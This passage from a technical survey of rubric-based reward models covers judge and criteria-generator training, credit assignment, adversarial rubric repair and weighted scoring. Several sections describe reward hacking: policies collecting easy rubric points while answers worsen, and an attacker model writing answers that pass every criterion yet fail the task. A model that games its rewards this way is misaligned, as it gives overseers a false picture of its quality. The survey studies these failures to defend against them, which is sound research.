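The phases make it easier to tell which model caused a difference in reward. All seven judgments in a group use the same criteria, so any difference in their rewards must come from the judging. When the six criteria sets are compared, the judge stays the same and only the criteria can explain the difference. In SPCT, by contrast, both the criteria and the critique change from one sample to the next, so a higher reward could come from a better criterion or a more careful critique.

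Storing the criteria saves computation and keeps them fixed while the judge trains. But the judge then trains on only one set of criteria per pair, even if that set is poor.

### The argument for training the judge first

Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a few sampled outputs, so the update varies with the sample. Training becomes less stable as this variance grows. Xu and colleagues argue that the generator's updates vary more than the judge's, which is why they train the judge first.

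Let p be the chance that the judge reaches the right verdict under a given criteria set. Let u be the gradient of the log-probability of a model's output, meaning the direction in which to change the model to make that output more likely, and let ‖u‖ be its length. The variances of the updates are

Judge, with fixed criteria: p(1 − p) · ‖u_judge‖²

Generator: E[p(1 − p) · ‖u_gen‖²] + Var(p · u_gen)

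The first term of the generator's variance has the same form as the judge's variance and reflects uncertainty about the verdict. The second term arises because different criteria sets have different chances of success and move the generator's parameters in different directions. The judge's variance lacks this second term because its criteria stay fixed.

The extra term does not guarantee that the generator's total is larger, because its gradient could be much shorter than the judge's. The proof therefore assumes that

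‖u_gen‖ / ‖u_judge‖ > √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + C · p)]

where C, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the generator's updates differ between criteria sets. If p is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the generator's gradient must be more than 0.68 times as long as the judge's.

Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild, arguing that the two models write texts of similar length and so have gradients of similar size. Their training settings give reason to doubt that the lengths are similar. The generator can write up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and the judge up to 1,024, and the judge has to discuss every criterion for both answers.

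A more serious problem is that the proof treats the judge's written reasoning as given, so that only the final verdict is random. In training, the judge samples its reasoning as well, and the reward affects all of it. Once u_judge covers the whole output, both variances take the same form:

E[R · ‖u‖²] − ‖E[R · u]‖²

where R is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The generator no longer has an extra source of variance. If the first term dominates, as it usually does when single samples are noisy, the generator's updates vary more only if its gradients are larger. The researchers did not measure the gradients of either model.

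The proof also omits GRPO's comparison with the group average, so the theorem describes a simpler algorithm than the one that trained Rubric-ARM. If all six criteria sets lead to the right verdict, the formula in the proof still pushes the generator towards each of them, but GRPO does not, because their rewards all equal the average.

Training the judge first should give the generator a more reliable signal, because a poor judge rewards bad criteria and rejects good ones. This simple argument is more convincing than a proof that the generator's updates are noisier. Even a correct proof would not settle the order of training, because those updates would be noisier whichever model went first.

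### Accuracy and ablations

Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM on the same ten sets of preference pairs as Rubric-RM. The last two columns show results on one of the ten, RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction following.

| Reward model | Average (%) | Average, five votes (%) | Precise instructions (%) | Precise instructions, five votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 58.9 | – | 21.9 | – |
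| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 73.0 | 34.4 | 40.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, generator trained first | 72.4 | 74.9 | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, no reward for checking each criterion | 72.6 | 75.5 | 25.6 | 43.8 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 46.2 |

Rubric-ARM beats Rubric-RM by 4.7 points and scores slightly above the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, at 74.0%. Scores improved on all ten tests. Accuracy also rose from 60.3% to 63.2% on creative writing, which neither model was trained on. Policies trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts improved too.

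Rubric-ARM is also faster than Rubric-RM because it writes fewer criteria. It takes 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, about a third of Rubric-RM's time. Its accuracy depends less on the order of the answers. Across six tests, changing the order moved its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for RRM-7B, a reasoning judge that doesn't use criteria.

The evidence for training the judge first is weaker than the 2.4-point difference suggests. Most of that difference comes from the test of precise instructions, where training the generator first lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine tests, the average fell by 0.8 points, and training the generator first did better on four of them. The results for the reward for checking each criterion follow the same pattern, with a drop of 0.6 points on the other nine tests. Voting recovers much of the loss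 on precise instructions, so both changes seem mainly to make individual judgments less reliable on that test.

Rubric-RM learned only by imitation, so the comparison with it shows roughly how much reinforcement learning adds. A successor, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives a cleaner estimate. It trained a generator and a judge that scores each answer separately, and reached 69.3% after imitation alone and 73.1% after reinforcement learning in turns.

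Neither comparison shows whether the imitation stage is necessary. The February 2026 version of the Rubric-ARM paper does not include a run without it. The closest evidence comes from SPCT, where skipping rejection sampling lowered performance by 1.2 points. But even without that step, SPCT's model had trained on more than a million general instruction examples, and an 8-billion-parameter model that starts with poor criteria and poor judgments might recover less easily.

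### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these rewards depend on the verdict, which creates a credit assignment problem because the reward does not identify which part of the output led to it. Suppose the label marks the plain answer about exercise as better than the technical one, and a generator writes four criteria sets with one criterion each.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reward | GRPO value |
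|---|---|---|---|
| A reader without medical training can follow it | Plain answer | 1 | +1 |
| It does not mention hormones | Plain answer | 1 | +1 |
| It explains how each benefit comes about | Technical answer | 0 | −1 |
| Each benefit has medical support | Technical answer | 0 | −1 |

The second criterion is irrelevant. It favours the plain answer only because the technical one mentions cortisol, yet it gets the same reward as the first. The fourth is sensible, but both answers meet it, and the judge guessed wrong. The criterion therefore gets the same penalty as one that favours the wrong answer.

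Real judgments contain this kind of error. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgments that correctly preferred the same answer. One identified a conversion error in the rejected answer. The other accepted the wrong result of "about 5 minutes" as correct and based its preference largely on presentation. A reward based only on the verdict would give both judgments the same score.

More data solves part of the problem. On other prompts, a criterion about hormones will favour the wrong answer about as often as the right one, so its rewards and penalties should cancel out. But more data will not remove criteria that match a bias in the labels. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, for example, a criterion that favours lists would earn a reward in about two thirds of the pairs in which only one answer had a list.

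The generator can also go unrewarded for good criteria because the judge misapplies them. Liu and Wang give an example in which the prompt requires the letter p at least 15 times. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote exactly that rule. One answer had 16 and the other 13, but the judge miscounted and chose the second in every run. If this pair appeared in training, the generator would receive no reward for the correct rule and could learn to stop writing rules that its judge cannot check.

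Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better criteria. Liu and Wang compared generated criteria with ones that experts had written from the prompt alone. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of the experts' criteria that a model finds with the share of its own criteria that match theirs. Rubric-ARM scored 23.6 on chat and 34.9 on instruction following, slightly above Rubric-RM's 22.8 and 32.2. It found fewer of the experts' criteria than Rubric-RM, but a larger share of its own criteria matched. Much of its advantage in accuracy may thus come from the judge.

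Rewarding Liu and Wang's own generator for correct verdicts lowered its F1 from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following, while its accuracy on the same prompts barely changed. The generator replaced explicit requirements with general qualities, partly because a tie earned no reward and pass-or-fail rules produce ties more easily than qualities that the judge scores from 0 to 100. Ties on chat prompts fell from 3.5% to 0.9%, but verdicts that depended on the general qualities were less accurate.

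### Ways to give credit more precisely

Rubric-ARM's alternating phases separate the generator's contribution from the judge's, but all the criteria in a set still share one reward, so a useless criterion can remain beside a good one, as it can in the OpenRubrics filter. Jiang and colleagues discourage useless criteria by subtracting a penalty for long or redundant sets. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.3%. The penalty favours short sets but does not identify which criterion was responsible for the verdict.

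Their judge's reward also depends less on luck. Because the judge scores each answer separately, one unusually low score for the worse answer could make a poor judgment of the better one look correct. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare each score with the average of n scores for the other answer. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, and the better answer's true average is higher by Δ, the chance of a correct comparison is

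Φ(Δ / (σ · √(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one score and 82% with five. Averaging removes random errors but not ones that the judge repeats.

False credit can also arise because a strong judge often finds the better answer unaided. SPCT and Rubric-ARM would then give the full reward to any criteria it happened to receive. C2 addresses this problem by comparing the judge's margin with and without the criteria. This comparison could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, though it would require extra judgments. It would still reward criteria that improve the verdict for an irrelevant reason.

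Other researchers reward the reasons directly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers emotional support conversations, where the generator also decides how much weight to give each kind of support. An additional reward encourages it to give the most weight to the kind most prominent in the preferred reply. This assumes that people prefer a reply because of its most prominent feature, which is often doubtful.

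*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead compares the judge's reasons with reasons people gave. The reward is the correctness of the verdict multiplied by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons, which is highest when the reasons people gave come first. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If the judge's first and third match, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. A correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward, so the judgment about exercise that relied on hormones would get none. This is the most direct remedy for the credit problem, but it requires people to explain their choices.

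## Improving criteria without human preference labels

SyncPL, C2, SPCT and Rubric-ARM all need preference pairs that people or models have already labelled. Without labels, researchers can have a language model write answers in a way that determines, or at least suggests, which is better, and then keep the criteria that favour the better answer.

### Choosing the label before writing the answer

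The usual substitute for human labels is to sample two answers and have a language model choose between them, which produces many wrong labels. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the label before the second answer is written. A model writes one answer, then rewrites it to fit a label of "more preferred" or "less preferred", making it better or worse on stated aspects such as helpfulness and relevance. In one example, it makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy.

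Shen and colleagues describe the trade-off with a weight, β. Training on artificial pairs is equivalent to training on natural, correctly labelled pairs with each example's loss multiplied by

β = P(example in the artificial data) / P(example in the natural data)

A β of 1 means no distortion. Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b 95% of the time, and a labelling model reverses the true label 20% of the time. The label "b is better" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 instead of 0.05, so training gives it 4.6 times the weight it should have. RMBoost avoids this labelling step, but its rewritten answers may differ from those a model would normally give. Its formula for β also ignores label errors because it assumes that the model always succeeds in making an answer better or worse.

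The researchers trained scalar reward models on these pairs and tested them on each dataset's own pairs. The table shows preference accuracy for one of these models, Gemini-Nano-2.

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own pairs | 67.6 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| RMBoost's pairs | 60.6 | 79.3 | 73.4 |
| Both | 68.4 | 94.1 | 82.8 |

The artificial pairs helped when added to human-labelled pairs but worked poorly in place of them. Naming aspects in the instructions mattered most on question answering. When the instructions asked only for a good or bad answer, the accuracy of a smaller reward model trained on both kinds of data fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as without any artificial pairs.

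### Testing one criterion at a time

*Rubrics on Trial*, from July 2026, uses artificial pairs to decide which criteria to keep. It trains no model and changes only the criteria set for a single prompt, which starts out empty. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model proposes adding a criterion or splitting an existing one into narrower ones. It sees the prompt, the current criteria, the results of earlier rounds and three reference answers.
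2. For pair A, the model writes an answer that meets the proposed criterion, then makes the smallest edit that breaks it.
3. For pair B, the model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that meets it. All four answers must meet the criteria already in the set.
4. A comparator, which sees the prompt and the answers but not the criteria, compares each pair twice. The criterion joins the set only if the comparator favours the answer that meets it in both pairs.

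The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a non-empty set stays the same for five rounds in a row.

Pair B is meant to detect unnecessary criteria. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In pair A, the original answer factorises the other three numbers, while the edited one gives only the letter of the right option. The comparator prefers the original because it explains the choice. In pair B, the original answer gives one reason, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and the edited one spreads the same argument over two steps. The comparator returns a tie, so the criterion fails.

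The writing process determines only which answer meets the criterion. The comparator still judges which answer is better, so the method replaces human labels with a model's labels on simpler comparisons.

A theorem in the paper supports comparing answers instead of the wording of criteria. It values a criteria set by the average quality of the policy's ordinary answers that meet every criterion. Ranking sets by this value gives the same order as training a policy on each, provided that training makes the policy meet all the criteria and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Adding a criterion raises the value by

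(1 − p) · Δ

where p is the share of answers meeting the current set that already meet the new criterion, and Δ is how much better those answers are, on average, than the ones that break it. If 80% already meet it and are better by 0.5 points, the gain is 0.1. The actual pairs do not measure Δ, however. One answer in pair A is a damaged copy, and pair B starts from an unusually good answer that breaks the criterion. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an accepted criterion improves a policy.

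A separate experiment supports the approach more directly. Gemini-3.1-Pro added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 criteria sets from each of three benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then had to identify the better version of each set. It was right 72%, 40% and 38% of the time on the three benchmarks when it read the criteria, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

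### Results and ablations

The main test covers nine sets of preference pairs: four from JudgeBench, four from RM-Bench, and one from RewardBench (its hard chat questions). DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone produces the criteria, without seeing the benchmark answers. GPT-4.1-mini then checks each answer against each criterion, and all criteria count equally.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Criteria written directly from the prompt | 71.1 |
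| One round of revision | 73.4 |
| Repeated rounds, comparing the text of the criteria | 74.3 |
| Pair A only | 76.1 |
| Pair B only | 77.3 |
| Full method | 79.2 |

The best competing method, which refines criteria by looking for differences between good answers, scored 76.0%. The trained generators from OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW scored 65% to 68%. This doesn't contradict their earlier results, because this test used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge instead of the judges trained to work with their criteria.

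Some of the improvement probably comes from solving the problem more reliably. The proposer is instructed to include the expected result, so a criterion can state the answer, as "Selects (C) 29" did in CDRRM's geometry problem. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 89.6%. A more capable judge should benefit less from this help. Consistent with this, the method added 11.5 points on JudgeBench as a whole with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge but only 3.1 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was already much more accurate with the direct criteria.

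### Attacking a criteria set

A set of sensible criteria can still let a bad answer through. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that searches for such answers, starting with a set of criteria written directly from the prompt.

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes its defect.
2. A judge checks that the answer passes every criterion.
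3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the criteria, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repairer makes the smallest change to the criteria that catches the defect.
5. The revision takes effect only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change is justified and preserves the other valid requirements.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original criteria checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks.

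Like *Rubrics on Trial*, RubricArmor updates the criteria without training a model. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. It stops early for more than half of the prompts, which means the attacker stopped finding successful attacks, but a stronger attacker might have found more.

On the same nine sets of pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in the other roles, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the initial criteria to 77.1% with the repaired ones. The best competing method reached 74.0%. On JudgeBench, the average set of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the repairs mostly rewrote existing criteria.

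Accuracy dropped when the attacker did not write out a flawed answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and on hard chat questions it was lower than with the initial criteria. When the attacker wrote an answer that met the criteria but had no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.8%. That version also skipped the quality judge, so the missing defect may not explain the whole drop.

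The averages of 79.2% and 77.1% are weak evidence of which method is better, because the starting criteria differed so much. The table gives accuracy on JudgeBench before and after revision, with the same judge throughout.

| Model writing the criteria | *Rubrics on Trial* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 → 64.0 | 61.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.2 → 81.5 | 67.7 → 76.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.7 → 86.2 | 85.4 → 86.3 |
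| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.3 → 78.8 | 83.5 → 87.5 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RubricArmor's initial criteria score almost five points higher than the final ones from *Rubrics on Trial*. Differences in the prompt or the model's reasoning settings may explain this. With GLM-5.1, both methods finish at about 86%, but RubricArmor's revisions add less than a point because its initial criteria already score close to that. A developer should therefore try a better initial prompt before running several rounds of revision.

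### Rewarding agreement between criteria sets

Both methods repeat their whole search for every new prompt. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) instead trains a generator that can write good criteria in one attempt. The generator learns from how well its different attempts agree. It does not revise its criteria and learn from the revisions, although Chen, Li and colleagues call the method "self-evolving".

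The generator first learns by imitation from about 207,000 existing examples of prompts with criteria. Reinforcement learning then needs only prompts. For each one, the generator writes eight criteria sets, and a fixed language model writes one answer to satisfy each set. The same fixed model scores every answer under every set. The main reward for set i is

rᵢ = (1/m) · Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the score that the answer written from set i gets under set j, Pⱼ is the highest score possible under set j, and m is the number of valid sets. Suppose there are three sets. An answer written from a broad set might get 0.9 under its own criteria and 0.8 and 0.7 under the others, for a reward of 0.8. An answer written from a set that covers only plain language might get 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, for a reward of 0.5.

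Smaller reward terms penalise redundant criteria and favour those that separate the eight answers. These terms apply only to the words of the relevant criterion, which gives more precise credit than Rubric-ARM's single reward per set. But the method treats two criteria as redundant whenever the same answers pass both, so it would penalise both of two different requirements if all eight answers met them.

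Training runs over a pool of prompts, and no test of the criteria determines when it stops. Afterwards, the generator writes criteria without any further comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested GenRubric on 700 prompts about health, finance, law and research reports, each with criteria written by experts. They ranked eight answers to each prompt under the generated criteria and under the expert ones. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

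| Generator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.169 | 40.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 0.281 | 48.9 |
| Imitation only | 0.324 | 55.7 |
| Imitation, then the agreement reward alone | 0.438 | 60.2 |
| Full GenRubric-8B | 0.452 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.434 | 58.0 |

The agreement reward accounts for nearly all of the gain after imitation. Some training prompts came from the same datasets as the test prompts, although the researchers excluded the test items. On professional subjects absent from training, the 8-billion-parameter model still had a higher correlation than its base model (0.210 versus 0.122), but both correlations are low.

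Criteria sets can agree because they share a mistake, rather than because they identify a real requirement. If none of the eight sets requires a safety warning, an answer without one is not penalised. The reward may also favour long lists of criteria, because an answer written to satisfy many criteria is more likely to meet those in other sets. GenRubric-8B's sets average 1,253 tokens, about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

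### Do constructed flaws resemble real ones?

A criterion that detects a planted error is useful only if real answers contain similar errors. Few models would write that Paris is in Asia, so a criterion that checks for that mistake would rarely affect a score.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested a related assumption. They inserted errors into worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems and trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct them. In multiplication, over 95% of the models' own errors also appeared among 10,000 planted samples. Yet gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and only 20% of its own. Qwen2.5's rate fell less on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but on Sudoku it fell from 94% to 8%. Although these small models were correcting their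 own work rather than applying criteria as judges, the experiment shows that covering the right errors in training may not be enough.

How hard a planted error is to find also depends on which model plants it. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, errors from GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the inserted errors may not be valid. Criteria may therefore catch only obvious mistakes if the planted errors are too easy to find, or reject good answers if the planted errors are not actual errors.

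The benchmark results for *Rubrics on Trial* and RubricArmor are evidence for using constructed answers. Neither method used the benchmark answers, yet both produced criteria that made judgments of those answers more accurate. A more direct test, which neither paper reports, would collect flawed answers from a policy during training and count how many the revised criteria catch.

A policy's answers can also be paired without planting a flaw in either. *EvoLM* (2026) pairs a policy's current answer with one from earlier in training and presumes that the later one is better. In a second kind of pair, one answer responds to the real question and the other to an altered version. In a third, only one of the answers is written with the criteria in view. Comparing earlier and later answers gives more natural differences, but it is less certain which answer is better. If the policy has learned to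 exploit its reward, the later answer may be worse, and training on the pair would teach the generator to favour the exploit.

### One model in every role

In *Rubrics on Trial*, one model proposes the criteria, writes and edits the answers, checks them and compares them. RubricArmor also uses a single model as its initial writer, attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. The same error can therefore pass every check. Suppose the model classifies 51 as prime, although it equals 3 × 17. It could propose "Selects 51" as a criterion, write a correct answer as the example that violates it, and then choose the wrong answer as the better one. In RubricArmor, the attacker could submit the correct answer as a flawed one, and the quality judge could confirm the supposed defect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the criteria.

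Both papers repeat their experiments with other models, and accuracy improves each time. But each repeat uses the new model in all of these roles, so it still checks its own work. Both papers also change only the final judge and keep the criteria fixed, which shows that the criteria are useful to other judges. Neither experiment shows how many mistakes an independent comparator or quality judge would catch. Chen and colleagues also replaced the judge in their final evaluation, and GenRubric still beat its base models, but they did not replace the model that writes and scores answers during training.

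A judge may also be too lenient with its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. It compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On the software tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers, but such mistakes were rare because it judged 97% of all criteria correctly. On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of 12 judges were more lenient with their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

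Pombal and colleagues found more bias when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria. The bias should matter less in *Rubrics on Trial*, because the same model writes both answers in a pair. RubricArmor is more vulnerable to it, because a quality judge that overlooks defects in its own model's writing would dismiss successful attacks, and the gaps they revealed would stay in the criteria.

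## Combining the judgments into one score

A judge that applies five criteria to an answer produces five results, but training a policy requires a single reward. One solution is to let the judge weigh the criteria itself, as the judges in Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and SPCT do. The other is to have the judge rule on each criterion separately and combine the results with a formula, usually a weighted average:

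s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here v is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. As in SyncPL's weighted-sum model, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. With the formula, a developer can see and change how much each criterion counts. A judge that weighs the criteria itself can adapt the weights to the answer, but the developer can't see them, and the judge may ignore a mandatory criterion.

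### Equal weights and mandatory criteria

Suppose a user asks for the health benefits of exercise in one sentence, and two answers get these results:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| It is one sentence long | Yes | No |
| Each benefit has medical support | Yes | Yes |
| It names at least three distinct benefits | No | Yes |
| It explains how each benefit comes about | No | Yes |

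With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.50. If the first criterion is mandatory, so that failing it gives a score of 0, A wins by 0.50 to 0.

Giving hard rules a larger weight offers weaker protection. Rubric-ARROW (Jiang et al.) gives each hard rule a weight of 3 and each principle a weight of 1. With these weights, A wins by 0.67 to 0.50. But if the set had two more principles that only B met, B would win again, by 0.63 to 0.50.

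A policy can exploit this during training by collecting easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Under a weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. Naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8. The answers may have already failed many of the groups before the deletion, so they had no credit to lose there.

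They also trained policies on the different rewards and scored the answers against separate criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0, the one trained on grouped criteria scored 34.9, and the one trained with a judge that scored the whole list at once scored 36.7. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). Strict rules were no better than letting the judge weigh the criteria. Every trained policy scored below the untrained model, which scored 54.1.

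Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all five criteria in a group passes only 59% of the time. A mandatory criterion is therefore safest when the judge can check it reliably.

### Where the weights come from

Equal weights also credit the same quality more than once when criteria overlap. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a less informative answer beats one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

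Asking a language model for the weights is the simplest alternative to equal weights, but it barely helped. Across six benchmarks, with the same criteria and yes/no results, equal weights averaged 73.0% and the language model's weights averaged 73.2%. A method that gives less weight to correlated criteria reached 74.7%.

Yang and colleagues' own method, ICW, reached about 75.7%. It asks a model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting the pair in both orders. If the two answers agree, the more important criterion should get α times the weight of the other. Otherwise, their weights should be equal. ICW puts these ratios in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as the weights, which match the ratios exactly when the ratios are consistent. For example, if α were 3 and the one-sentence rule beat the other three criteria, which tied with each other, the weights would be 3, 1,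 1 and 1, as in Rubric-ARROW. If the ratios conflict too much, the model compares the criteria again.

A set of seven criteria needs 42 comparisons per round, but the resulting weights apply to every answer to the prompt. The researchers chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results. However, accuracy changed little once α was at least 2. ICW does not directly remove overlap, so if the model rates three near-duplicate criteria as equally important, each keeps its full weight.

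*From Structure to Validity* found less room for improvement. With the criteria and judgments fixed, three other ways of combining the judgments changed accuracy by −1.7 to +0.3 points. However, the baseline already used importance scores from a model, so the experiment does not show how equal weights would have performed.

### When equal weights are not equal

Yes/no results discard the judge's confidence and produce many ties. A finer score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", which is large when the judge is confident that an answer meets the criterion. But with these scores, equal weights no longer give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that do not. With equal weights, meeting a criterion with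 a gain of 20 raises the total four times as much as meeting one with a gain of 5.

Equalising the gains made rankings worse, even though the researchers used the true label for every criterion to do it. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their errors.

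Limiting extreme scores worked better. Fan and colleagues split all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster and take the median of each. They then move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. If the medians were −10 and 12, a score of 30 would count as 12, so one very confident judgment could not outweigh several moderate ones. This raised the share of perfect rankings from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral and from 84.9% to 85.4% with Qwen3.6-27B. But on the dataset's test split, Qwen did slightly better with the raw scores (81.6% versus 81.0%).

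These experiments define the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer truly meets, so they do not test whether people would agree with the ranking. This also limits the paper's finding that the dataset's official importance weights are unreliable, because a test that counts every criterion equally is a poor way to measure the benefit of unequal weights.

### Judging answers together or one at a time

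A judge that sees two answers together can pick up small differences that it would miss when scoring them separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 rated 59.8% of pairs as ties when it scored each answer from 0 to 100, but 3.9% when it compared the answers directly. With direct comparison, the paper's measure of correct decisions rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

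Even with criteria, a model can do much worse when it scores answers separately than when it compares them. With GPT-4.1-Mini's criteria, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 71.3% when it compared two answers, but Jiang and colleagues found that it averaged only 42.1% when it scored them separately. The lower figure probably counts ties as errors, because guessing would beat 42.1% on most of these tests.

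Direct comparison is prone to position bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, which is also when direct comparison would be most useful. Running both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons. A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot have this bias.

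Scoring n answers one at a time also takes only n judge calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For the ten answers that GRPO might sample for one prompt, *RewardAnything* (2025) calculates that this means 10 calls instead of 45. Judging each pair in both orders would raise the 45 to 90. Comparing each answer with only a few others takes fewer calls, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that an answer's reward then depends on which answers it is compared with. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* points out that pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

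A compromise is to show the judge all the answers in one call. In that call, *RewardAnything* ranks the answers, and SPCT gives each one its own score. The answers still appear in some order, so position bias can return.

Preference pairs don't include a correct score for either answer, but Rubric-ARROW and CE-RM use them to train a judge that scores one answer at a time. *IRPM* (2026) does the same to reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

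### Rubric-ARROW: comparing scores with an average

In Rubric-ARROW, the May 2026 successor to Rubric-ARM, the judge evaluates one answer at a time and marks each criterion true or false. The score for a criterion is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", so a 95% probability of "true" gives 0.90 and a 60% probability gives 0.20. Two answers that pass the same criteria can therefore get different totals.

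In training, the judge's reward for each score depends on how that score compares with the other answer's average. Suppose the preferred answer gets 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the other gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4. The preferred answer's first two scores are above 0.4, so each earns a reward of 1, and the third earns 0. The other answer's first two scores are below 0.5, so each earns 1, and the third earns 0. The label only shows which answer is preferred, but each of the six judgments gets its own reward.

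The formula in Jiang and colleagues' appendix implements the generator's penalty for long or redundant criteria as a small bonus for brevity, and it does not measure redundancy. A criteria set receives 1 if it ranks the answers correctly and −1 otherwise. The shortest correct set receives 1.1 if the correct sets average at least five criteria.

GRPO can greatly amplify this small bonus. If all six sets for a prompt are correct and only the shortest earns 1.1, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that set an advantage of about +2.24 and the others −0.45. On easy prompts, the generator therefore learns mainly to write fewer criteria, even if the longer sets are better.

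A majority vote over five runs raises Rubric-ARROW's average accuracy from 73.1% to 75.6%. If the generator is trained without the brevity bonus, accuracy with voting is only 74.3%. Rubric-ARM, which compares two answers directly, reaches 76.2% on the same tests with five votes. Scoring answers one at a time is thus nearly as accurate as direct comparison on these tests, and developers can use the scores for groups of any size.

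The evidence that probabilities break ties well is mixed. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, they resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, a similar test, they resolved 68 of 115, compared with 67 for random probabilities. Their clearer advantage was in rarely overturning verdicts that were already right.

### CE-RM: one criteria set for every answer

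CE-RM, from January 2026, is a 4-billion-parameter model that writes criteria from the prompt alone and uses the same set to score every answer. Hu and colleagues first tested this idea with an untrained Qwen3-Max judge:

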